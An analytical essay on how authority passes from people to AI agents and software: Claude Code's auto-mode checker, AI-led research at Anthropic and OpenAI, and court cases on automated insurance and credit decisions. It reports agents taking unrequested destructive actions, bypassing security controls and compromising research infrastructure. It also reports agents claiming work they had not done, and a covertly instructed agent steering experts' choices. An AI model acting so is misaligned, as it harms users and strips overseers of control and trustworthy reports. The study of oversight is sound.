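Anthropic also looked for harm outside the experiment, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

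These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often each mode led to harm overall. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual approval sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions. At Anthropic's rates, about six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged auto mode sessions would contain serious harm. Auto mode would then be slightly worse overall, despite its much lower share. It could also be better overall if the systems flagged fewer auto mode sessions.

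Users chose their own modes, and those who chose manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. Some harmful actions in their sessions may also have run without anyone reviewing them, because users could approve types of command in advance. Manual mode keeps the broadest of these advance approvals, which Auto mode sets aside. Part of the difference between the modes might therefore come from earlier approvals rather than users approving requests carelessly.

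Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because an agent that runs for hours without interruption is more useful to customers. The company says auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25 per cent more proposed code changes. Its experiment is still better evidence than the comparison of flagged sessions, because the testers and the checker reviewed the same commands and the right answer was known in advance.

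### The checker becomes the default

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. From 14 August, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started with the checker, rather than the user, reviewing actions. Users could switch back, and those who had already chosen another default would at most be asked whether they wanted to change it. Large companies and customers using Claude through cloud providers had to opt in at first.

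On 22 October, Anthropic extended the change, announcing that from the following week auto mode would be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. More recent versions of Claude Code also start in auto mode on every plan when used interactively in a terminal or the VS Code editor. *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026) described this change on 23 November.

The data Anthropic published in August came only from Claude Code, so they provide little evidence about the other apps. The company had warned in February that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before releasing it. They cannot test an email to a customer in the same way, or take it back once the customer has read it.

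The authority to approve single actions thus passed from people to a second machine, largely because people were using that authority poorly. This supports the 2018 survey's claim that organisations would give more authority to machines that perform better. But the supplier, not the teams that use the agent, made the change. A developer who never opens the settings may hand over her right of approval without deciding to. She can take it back, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

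If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The user then has to judge an agent that has just tried several actions the checker blocked as unsafe. In the experiment, testers approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that the checker blocked. Someone who knows that the checker has blocked a command would presumably review it more carefully, but Anthropic has not reported a test of this. As Bainbridge would have predicted, people are left with the cases that the automation could not settle, and they have had less practice at judging them.

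### Real authority over plans

People might lose real authority over single steps but keep it over plans. A developer who chooses the design, divides the work into parts and sets limits may not need to approve every command. The 39 per cent rejection rate and the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues both support this idea. The interview participants drafted plans with agents, questioned the agents' choices and sometimes wrote the crucial code themselves to show what they wanted. They did this work at the start partly to reduce reviewing and repairs later.

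Other developers also prefer to make fewer, larger decisions. *Hedwig* (2026) proposes a system for adjusting a coding agent's autonomy and surveys 21 experienced users. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened. But 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of the code.

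Approving a plan gives a user little control if the agent does not follow it. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) examined 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to find complaints about how agents had carried out delegated work, and it identified 6,623 failures. In 11.5 per cent, the agent had departed from the expected course, often a plan the user had approved. In another 10.3 per cent, it had reported doing something it had not done. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged but claimed to have updated it.

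People complained 276 times that an agent had taken a consequential step without asking, and 81 times that it had asked needlessly. These counts don't measure how common either problem is, because people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about an unnecessary question.

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users about the 23 kinds of failure they had identified. The kinds that users considered most serious were generally those they thought hardest to notice (a correlation of −0.61), including bypassing a security control and taking a consequential action without permission. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than those who had not but thought it plausible. This offers limited reassurance because people can only report the failures they noticed, and someone whose agent had bypassed a control without her knowledge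 would say that it had never happened to her.

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed were vulnerable to this problem because they often treated the plan as a faithful record of what the agent had done. If the plan looked good, they assumed the code was good too. Some also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. A developer who reviews code this way has authority over the plan but only nominal control over whether the agent follows it.

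Others reviewed much more thoroughly. One participant read and approved every line, because colleagues who connected their own systems to the code relied on that participant to know exactly how it worked. Another participant, however, let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for demos. Developers using the same kind of agent can therefore keep full control of the details or almost none, depending on what they expect to have to explain later.

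Mittal and colleagues recommend that people oversee the terms on which they delegated the work instead of approving individual actions. A progress report could group the agent's actions by goal so that the user can see where the agent departed from her request. The researchers did not test such a design. Most of them work at Microsoft, as do Dhanorkar and her colleagues. Microsoft has its own coding agents, so their research is independent of Anthropic but not of the industry.

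The agent can also shape the plan by deciding which options the user chooses from. In Anthropic's February study, the most common reason Claude Code stopped work on its own initiative was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 per cent).

Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an Anthropic experiment, published in October 2026, on how much an agent can influence experts' choices. Fifty experienced analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. They made four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two reasonable options. The researchers had secretly instructed the agent to argue for one of the two options, picked at random, without distorting the data.

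The analysts chose the agent's preferred option 86 per cent of the time. If the agent had had no influence, they would have chosen it about half the time. So on average, reversing the agent's preference would have reversed the analyst's choice in about 72 out of 100 decisions. Analysts who had already stated a preference changed their minds in 60 per cent of cases when the agent argued for the other option. Yet 52 per cent of those who answered a questionnaire afterwards thought the final recommendation mostly reflected their own judgement.

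The experiment shows that a person can make every decision in a plan, feel that the result is her own and still mostly follow the agent's preferences. Following the agent did no harm here because both options were defensible, and an analyst may reasonably accept a good argument. The experiment does not show whether analysts would have accepted a bad method.

The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54 per cent of the analysts recommended this, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured the other approach. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the effect was not statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.069, one-sided test). The researchers explain that the recommendation depended more on the numerical results and on a threshold for effectiveness that the programme had to meet. The analysts may have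 been harder to sway because they could check the agent's arguments against a fixed standard.

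## Who leads the research at AI laboratories

The companies that build coding agents also use them to develop the next generation of AI. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published figures on how much of this research their agents do. Both delegated the work deliberately, but leadership could still have passed to the agents informally, through thousands of separate requests that nobody added up.

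### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development (R&D), up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figure comes from the prototype Anthropic R&D Automation Index, one of several measures in the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. In Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, researchers split the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels that matter most for the index:

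- At AL0, AI plays no part.
- At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without any human involvement.

Anthropic found no work at AL5 in any area it measured. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or AL4, and roughly two-thirds was at AL3.

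"Leads" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. At AL4, a person can still choose the task, write the prompt and supervise the work. A translator given a novel and a deadline also completes most of a task from a brief instruction, without leading the publishing house.

Anthropic compiled the index by examining internal records of its work, including Slack messages, and having its own models rate the level of automation. Those models may overstate Claude's contribution. Written records also miss decisions people make in conversation, which probably concern the direction of research more often than the details of code. Leaving out these decisions would make Claude's share look larger than it is. If these errors were about the same size in February and August, the rise is more reliable than either figure.

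The rise could still exaggerate the change, because work counts as AI-led only once it reaches AL4. Suppose AL4 allowed at most one correction per task, and an agent needed two in February and one in August. The share of work it led would rise from 0% to 100%, although people were making only one fewer correction per task.

To arrive at its figure, Anthropic had to work out from its records who had been leading each task, which is some evidence of an informal transfer. If managers had formally assigned the lead to a person or to Claude, the company could have counted the assignments.

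A research leader chooses the problem, plans the work, decides on the next step as results come in, reviews what the team produces and answers for the result. A single figure cannot separate these tasks. Agents have taken over most decisions about how to carry out the work and a growing share of the reviewing. They have also become better at suggesting next steps, though there is little evidence that they choose them better than researchers do. People still choose the main problems, and people and companies still answer for the results. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from the two companies themselves.

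### Choosing the problem

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the company, people still set research priorities, choose which ideas and findings to pursue, and decide when to scale up, pause or release a system.

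OpenAI also used Epoch AI's list of tasks to classify the text and code that its researchers' agents produced. High-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weak evidence that people set the priorities, because an important decision can take very few words. For example, a team might abandon an approach because an agent wrote "this approach will not scale" in a report, and that sentence would be a tiny fraction of what the agent wrote that day.

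Stronger evidence is that OpenAI's management stopped some of the research. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Computing power used for models of that class fell by 59 per cent in the following week, though increased use for other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. People could therefore halt or redirect research, but in July they did so only after finding out what the agents had done.

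Anthropic has tested how far agents can get when people choose only the problem and the measure of success. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, describes a project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured progress from the weak model's performance alone to the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of that gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 per cent.

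The agents spent a total of 800 hours on the problem, about ten times what two people work in one 40-hour week, and used about $18,000 worth of computing. Their result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People had also designed the score that the agents used to measure their progress. Much of the leadership in this project was finding a question that a score could settle, and the experiment did not test whether agents could do that.

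People may also keep the right to choose research problems but lose some real authority over the choice. Anthropic reports a sharp increase in new ideas and projects among employees who work with its models, far more than the company can pursue. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who has more proposals than she can investigate tends to accept what her subordinates favour. If AI agents help write the proposals and the summaries that managers use to compare them, the agents could influence the research agenda without choosing any projects. Neither company has published a measure of this influence.

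### Planning the work

The most detailed figures on planning are for ordinary users rather than laboratory staff. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what would count as done, while execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write.

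On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. Claude took about 16 actions between instructions when it made over 80 per cent of the planning decisions, compared with about eight when the user made over 80 per cent of the execution decisions.

Claude therefore made almost a third of the planning decisions, even though people were using it to carry out their own projects. The average does not show how important those decisions were, because choosing a project's goal and choosing the format of a report may each count as one decision. It also does not show who influenced a decision, so the analysts who mostly chose the method that Claude had secretly been told to favour would probably count as having made those choices themselves. The average can also overstate Claude's control, because a user may be happy to leave a minor planning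 decision to Claude and still control everything she cares about.

The study excluded sessions that ran without a person taking part, which make up a substantial share of use. People presumably make fewer of the decisions in those sessions, so they may make less than 70 per cent of the decisions across all work with Claude Code.

Users who knew more about the subject delegated more with each instruction. A typical prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. More knowledgeable users also succeeded more often. The researchers counted a session as a verified success if a model judged that it had achieved its aim and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached this standard in 15 per cent of sessions, while users with at least intermediate knowledge reached it in 28 to 33 per cent. These rates compare similar tasks, but experts may still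 differ from novices in ways they do not capture.

This supports part of the remark behind the 2018 prediction, which linked the transfer of leadership to differences in how well people work with machines. If an expert's instruction produces twelve actions and a novice's only five, the expert can direct more of a team's work. Leadership might then pass from one colleague to another rather than to the machine. The study covers individual sessions, so it cannot show whether this happens in teams.

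### Choosing the next step

Controlling the initial plan matters less if later decisions set most of a project's direction. Anthropic argues that AI research usually advances when researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and rarely through a brilliant new idea. On this view, whoever makes the small decisions in that process leads much of the research, even if somebody else chose the problem.

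The company tested how well its models make such decisions by reviewing sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It picked 129 moments when a researcher took a detour that set the work back. It gave various Claude models only the session up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which also had access to how the session turned out, then judged whether the researcher's step or the model's was better.

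Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's decision 51 per cent of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, did so 64 per cent of the time. But Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher's decision had room for improvement, and even then the older model did barely better than the researcher. The company uses the test to compare its models with one another and says that it is not a like-for-like comparison with human judgement.

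At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time, according to a footnote. The judge is therefore unlikely to have simply favoured anything written by Claude. The result also allows a rough estimate of what would happen if a researcher always followed Claude's suggestion.

Suppose 30 of a researcher's 100 decisions are poor and the other 70 are strong. At these rates, Claude's suggestion would be better than her own decision in about 19 of the poor cases and 14 of the strong ones, or 33 in total. It would be better more than half the time only if at least 69 of her 100 decisions were poor. She could gain a lot by following Claude only when she was about to go wrong, but she would have to recognize those cases. In experiments by Fügener and colleagues, people who labelled photographs with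 an AI could not tell which cases they would get wrong.

OpenAI reported in September that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company concludes that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks. But agents completed the rest of these tasks without any intervention, and a human researcher might also get advice during a day's work. The figure does not distinguish a correction that saved the project from a reminder about a file name, so it cannot show whether people or agents were leading.

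The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Anthropic's June report a "bait and switch", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control*. He argued that the company had shown faster coding under human direction, not a system that improves itself. The next-step test supports him for now, since it gives no reason to think that Claude would direct the research better than the people directing it. The increase from 51 to 64 per cent in five months suggests that his objection could weaken.

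### Reviewing the work

Human review has become a bottleneck because agents can produce code faster than people can read it. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026. Its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

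The company explains this with Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall speed. Suppose a change to a program takes eight hours to write and two hours to review. If an agent writes it eight times as fast, the whole job takes three hours instead of ten. Review now takes up two-thirds of the time rather than a fifth, and the job can never take less than two hours, however fast the writing becomes. To go faster than that, a company has to review less carefully or let a machine do some of the reviewing.

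Anthropic now delegates some code review to Claude, which checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they become part of the codebase. When the company applied this automated reviewer to past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website, all of which human engineers had missed. The analysis does not show how many of the bugs that engineers did catch would have got past Claude, which would matter if it were to replace them.

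Claude also monitors other agents on a much larger scale than people could. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most urgent to people.

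People therefore saw about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. Fifty careful reviews may well be more useful than thousands of reflexive approvals like those in the coding experiment. But automated systems select the 50 cases, so the reviewers' authority depends on whether those systems pick out the ones that matter. These monitors also look for dangerous behaviour, not for harmless experiments that lead to false conclusions.

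Some of the evidence that agents do good work also relies on AI reviewers. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up by 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the sessions, and counted one as a success only if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. If engineers pay less attention, they will notice and correct fewer mistakes, and the model may then count flawed sessions as successes.

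### Answering for the result

The companies' figures contain no evidence that accountability has moved to an AI. At AL4, a person supervises the work, and OpenAI says people decide whether to release a system. But accountability includes a duty to explain, and even the people in charge may find it hard to say how much the AI contributed to their research.

The main outside attempt to find out who leads the research is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to the news agency AP (2026), the assessment found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This does not show who leads the research, because a laboratory could double its pace while people made every important choice, if agents did the time-consuming work in between.

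METR had extensive access to Anthropic, but readers of its assessment cannot see most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic removed this evidence, explaining that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which important evidence was missing. Secrecy is only part of the difficulty, because people with full access also disagree or are unsure about what the evidence means. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

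In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. He also proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would design and build their own successors without people. Unlike readers who see only a percentage, evaluators who can follow a project from the first prompt to the final decision could check whether the index's ratings match what happened.

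### Misjudging who leads

Jadad, who places work on a spectrum from human-led to AI-led, warns that leaders may misread where they stand on it. Earlier sections give reasons to take this warning seriously. About half of the analysts who answered a questionnaire after working with a secretly biased agent thought the final recommendation mostly reflected their own judgement. Engineers at Anthropic said they kept design and planning for themselves, but their use of Claude for such work was growing.

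Asking the staff is therefore a poor way to measure a transfer of leadership. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a response to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also criticises the report for overlooking that AI could substantially speed up research well before it automates all of it. Similarly, a company that looks only for the moment when people are no longer needed to lead research could miss a long period in which they are present but decide less and less.

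One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything worked, nothing they did seemed to matter. When everything broke, the employee realised "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is one person's account, but it illustrates how a misjudgement can last, because as long as the work goes well, nothing forces a leader to find out whether she still understands it.

Leaders can also make the opposite mistake of believing that an agent leads when it only carries out instructions well. A manager who hears that Claude "leads" a quarter of Anthropic's research might conclude that her team no longer needs a senior researcher. Under Anthropic's definition, someone still had to supervise that work, and the higher success rates of knowledgeable Claude Code users suggest that the supervisor's expertise matters.

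### Letting an agent lead for part of a task

A temporary transfer of leadership may do no harm. In human teams, whoever knows most about the current problem often takes charge for a while. An anaesthetist may direct an operating theatre when a patient stops breathing, and the surgeon resumes the lead once the danger is over. If an agent is better at one part of a project, insisting that a person lead that part would make the work worse and give her only nominal control.

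Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one setting after another, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Claude led the investigation in that it chose each step. But the engineer had chosen the problem, the task had a clear end, and anyone could check whether the jobs had stopped crashing.

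Open-ended research often has no obvious point at which the lead returns to a person, and a plausible result can take as much skill to assess as to produce. Within minutes, people in the Lego experiments who had not made the plan knew less about what their team was doing. A researcher who handed over the lead for a month would need time to catch up before resuming it. Some engineers already worry that their skills are fading.

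An agent can lead part of a project safely if someone has agreed beforehand when its turn ends and can judge its work. If Bainbridge was right that people learn a process properly only by working on it, researchers gain that ability largely by doing research. If agents lead whole projects, fewer people will gain it, and a laboratory that wants to keep capable reviewers will have to leave some research to people even when an agent could do it faster.

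## Legal tests for a real human decision

An AI laboratory can decide how much of its research people must still lead. Insurers, banks and employers often have less choice, because the law may require a person to decide about someone's medical bills, loan or job. Such a law may require only that a person was present, which is easy to record, and a signature may be enough. It may also require that the person had influence, which is hard to prove and easy to fake, because it means that they knew enough to judge the case and could have changed the outcome.

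Two disputes in American health insurance depend on this difference. In both, the insurer says people made the decisions, and the patients say software did.

### Denials signed in batches

In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported how the insurer Cigna rejected claims for common medical tests. A system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", flagged claims that did not match Cigna's list of accepted tests and procedures for each diagnosis. According to former employees, the company's doctors then rejected these claims in batches with an electronic signature, without opening the patients' files.

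Company documents showed that doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 such denials over two months in 2022, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year.

On this account, the doctors had formal authority over every claim but almost no real authority, because the procedure gave them no reason to look beyond the software's result. The software was simple and only compared two codes with a list.

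The system also made financial sense only if nobody reviewed the claims closely. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, less than a proper review might have cost. A law requiring such a review would therefore remove much of the financial reason for denying these claims.

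Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings. In a later statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the company added that the review happens only after treatment, so no patient goes without care because of it. It also said that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm", and repeated in its formal answer to the court that PxDx is not an algorithm (Cigna, 2025).

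### The judge's objection to pushing a button

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance policies promised that a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise, because the patients' own complaint described doctors using PxDx to deny the claims.

Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the policy's plain language does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law already reserved such denials for licensed doctors and other competent health professionals, and Cigna argued that its doctors satisfied this rule too. The judge answered that, as alleged, someone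 who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

The judge therefore read both the contract and the statute as requiring influence, although neither used that word. The ruling settles that a signature alone would not be enough. Because a court assumes at this stage of a lawsuit that the complaint is true, it has not decided what Cigna's doctors actually did.

A right to a human decision is of little use to someone who cannot find out how the company made the decision. Three of the six patients could not pursue their claims about PxDx because they had no evidence to counter a Cigna medical officer's declaration. The officer stated that anyone whose claim fails a PxDx review receives a particular letter, and that no such letters existed for these three. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that insurers in several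 cases have denied that an algorithm handled the patient's claim, and that proving otherwise can be difficult.

By August 2026, two patients remained as plaintiffs, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The trial was set for 30 November 2027. On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

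### Staff held to a predicted length of stay

The case against UnitedHealth concerns people who knew their patients but may not have been free to act on what they knew. Gene Lokken, aged 91, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate and others sued in Minnesota in November 2023, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

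The suit is about nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. *Denied by AI*, a summary by the health news outlet STAT of its own investigation, says naviHealth employees had to follow these estimates almost exactly or risk dismissal. An article reposted by the AI Incident Database reports that case managers had to keep nursing home stays within 3 per cent of the projected days in 2022 and 1 per cent in 2023.

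For a projected stay of 20 days, 3 per cent is about 14 hours and 1 per cent about 5. STAT calls the 1 per cent an overall target, so a case manager may have been able to extend one patient's stay by shortening another's, but she could not have acted on a belief that the program underestimated most patients' needs.

UnitedHealth and naviHealth told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide. A naviHealth spokesperson said that the lawsuit had no merit and that the company did not use the model to decide on coverage, according to The Hospitalist. Both sides could be describing the same procedure. If a case manager recommends an end date close to the program's estimate, and a doctor who trusts her recommendation issues the denial, the doctor formally makes the decision, but the estimate still determines most outcomes.

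The lawsuit also led to the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that the figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than average, so the error rate among the other 9,980 denials could be much lower. But nobody reviewed those denials again, so the high reversal rate did little to correct the program or the people who followed it.

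### What UnitedHealth must disclose

The surviving claims in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota rest on UnitedHealth's promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make its decisions. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) lets the plaintiffs see documents on whether nH Predict was "designed to supplant physician decision-making", on the savings UnitedHealth expected, and on how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the program. The company must also hand over performance evaluations, pay records and disciplinary records for the coordinators and medical directors who recommend care.

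It does not have to disclose the program's source code or data. This division is sensible if the question is who decided. The code could show how nH Predict arrives at 19 days, but a record of what happened to employees who recommended 25 days would reveal more about their authority.

UnitedHealth objected that some of the requests rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The court left that dispute for later. The court also cited a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account, but stricter instructions to human reviewers could also have caused it.

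*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. In August 2026, the parties were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether software or people made the decisions at either insurer.

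### California's rule for insurers

A claim for breach of contract depends on what the insurer promised, and an insurer could promise less in future. A statute applies whatever the insurer promises. California's SB 1120, which its sponsor called the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It allows only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, and bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on that ground, according to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*.

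The law goes further than the older Californian rule in the Cigna case because it requires the professional to consider the requesting doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances. A professional cannot do this without opening the patient's file. The law covers algorithms and "other software tools" as well as AI, so an insurer gains little by arguing that its system is too simple to count as AI. An insurer's tool also may not base its determination solely on data about groups of people, which would restrict a program that only compared a patient with six million others.

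The California Legislature's *California SB 1120* (2024) therefore tests for influence mainly by prescribing what the reviewer has to read. It requires a decision within 72 hours for some urgent requests, but sets no minimum review time and no limit on how many cases a doctor may handle. An insurer could record that its doctors opened every file and still fire those who disagreed with the software too often. The records would prove that the doctors had access to the information, but a court would still have to determine whether they were free to use it.

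### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

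Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a decision falls outside the article only if someone with the authority and competence to change it oversees it and considers all the relevant data. A "token gesture", such as a clerk pressing a key, is not enough, even though a literal reading of "solely" would exempt any decision that involved a person.

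The EU Court of Justice considered a harder arrangement in its SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21) of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to delete some that was allegedly wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information to its customers, who made the decisions themselves.

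OQ complained to Hesse's data protection authority, which took no action. OQ then went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU Court of Justice whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan.

The judges ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. They gave "decision" a broad meaning that includes the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. No one disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The judges also concluded that the score affected people significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led to a loan refusal in almost all cases.

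The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the applicant under the rules for automated decisions. The lender would have to explain it but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at it. The judgment closes this gap by placing the duties on the company that produces the score. National law can still authorise scoring with suitable safeguards, and the judges left it to the Wiesbaden court to examine whether German law did so properly.

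This test depends on how closely the outcome follows the machine's output rather than on who signs the decision, so it comes close to measuring real authority as Aghion and Tirole define it. The same reasoning would suit the UnitedHealth case, although European law does not apply there. If staff almost always ended care on the date nH Predict predicted, the prediction could count as the decision, whatever the company called it.

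However, a high rate of agreement with the score does not prove that loan officers followed it blindly. Suppose a bank receives 200 low scores in a year and refuses 196 of the applicants. Its loan officers may have relied on the score without thinking, or they may have read all 200 files and decided for themselves to refuse 196. The judgment contains no test for telling these two cases apart, and no threshold for how often a lender must depart from the score before the lender stops drawing strongly on it.

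### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rule after leaving the EU and then rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The government may also issue regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

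The Act writes a test of human influence into the statute, whereas the GDPR had left it to guidelines and judges. Passing the test also matters less than before, because British organisations may now make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, provided that they tell the people affected, let them make their case, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health.

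That relies heavily on people asking for a human after the decision. Cigna expected about 5 per cent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, according to ProPublica. At that rate, only about 500 of 10,000 automated refusals would reach a human reviewer. People might contest a refused mortgage more readily than a $350 bill for a blood test, but a safeguard that depends on complaints will miss people who do not know they have grounds to complain.

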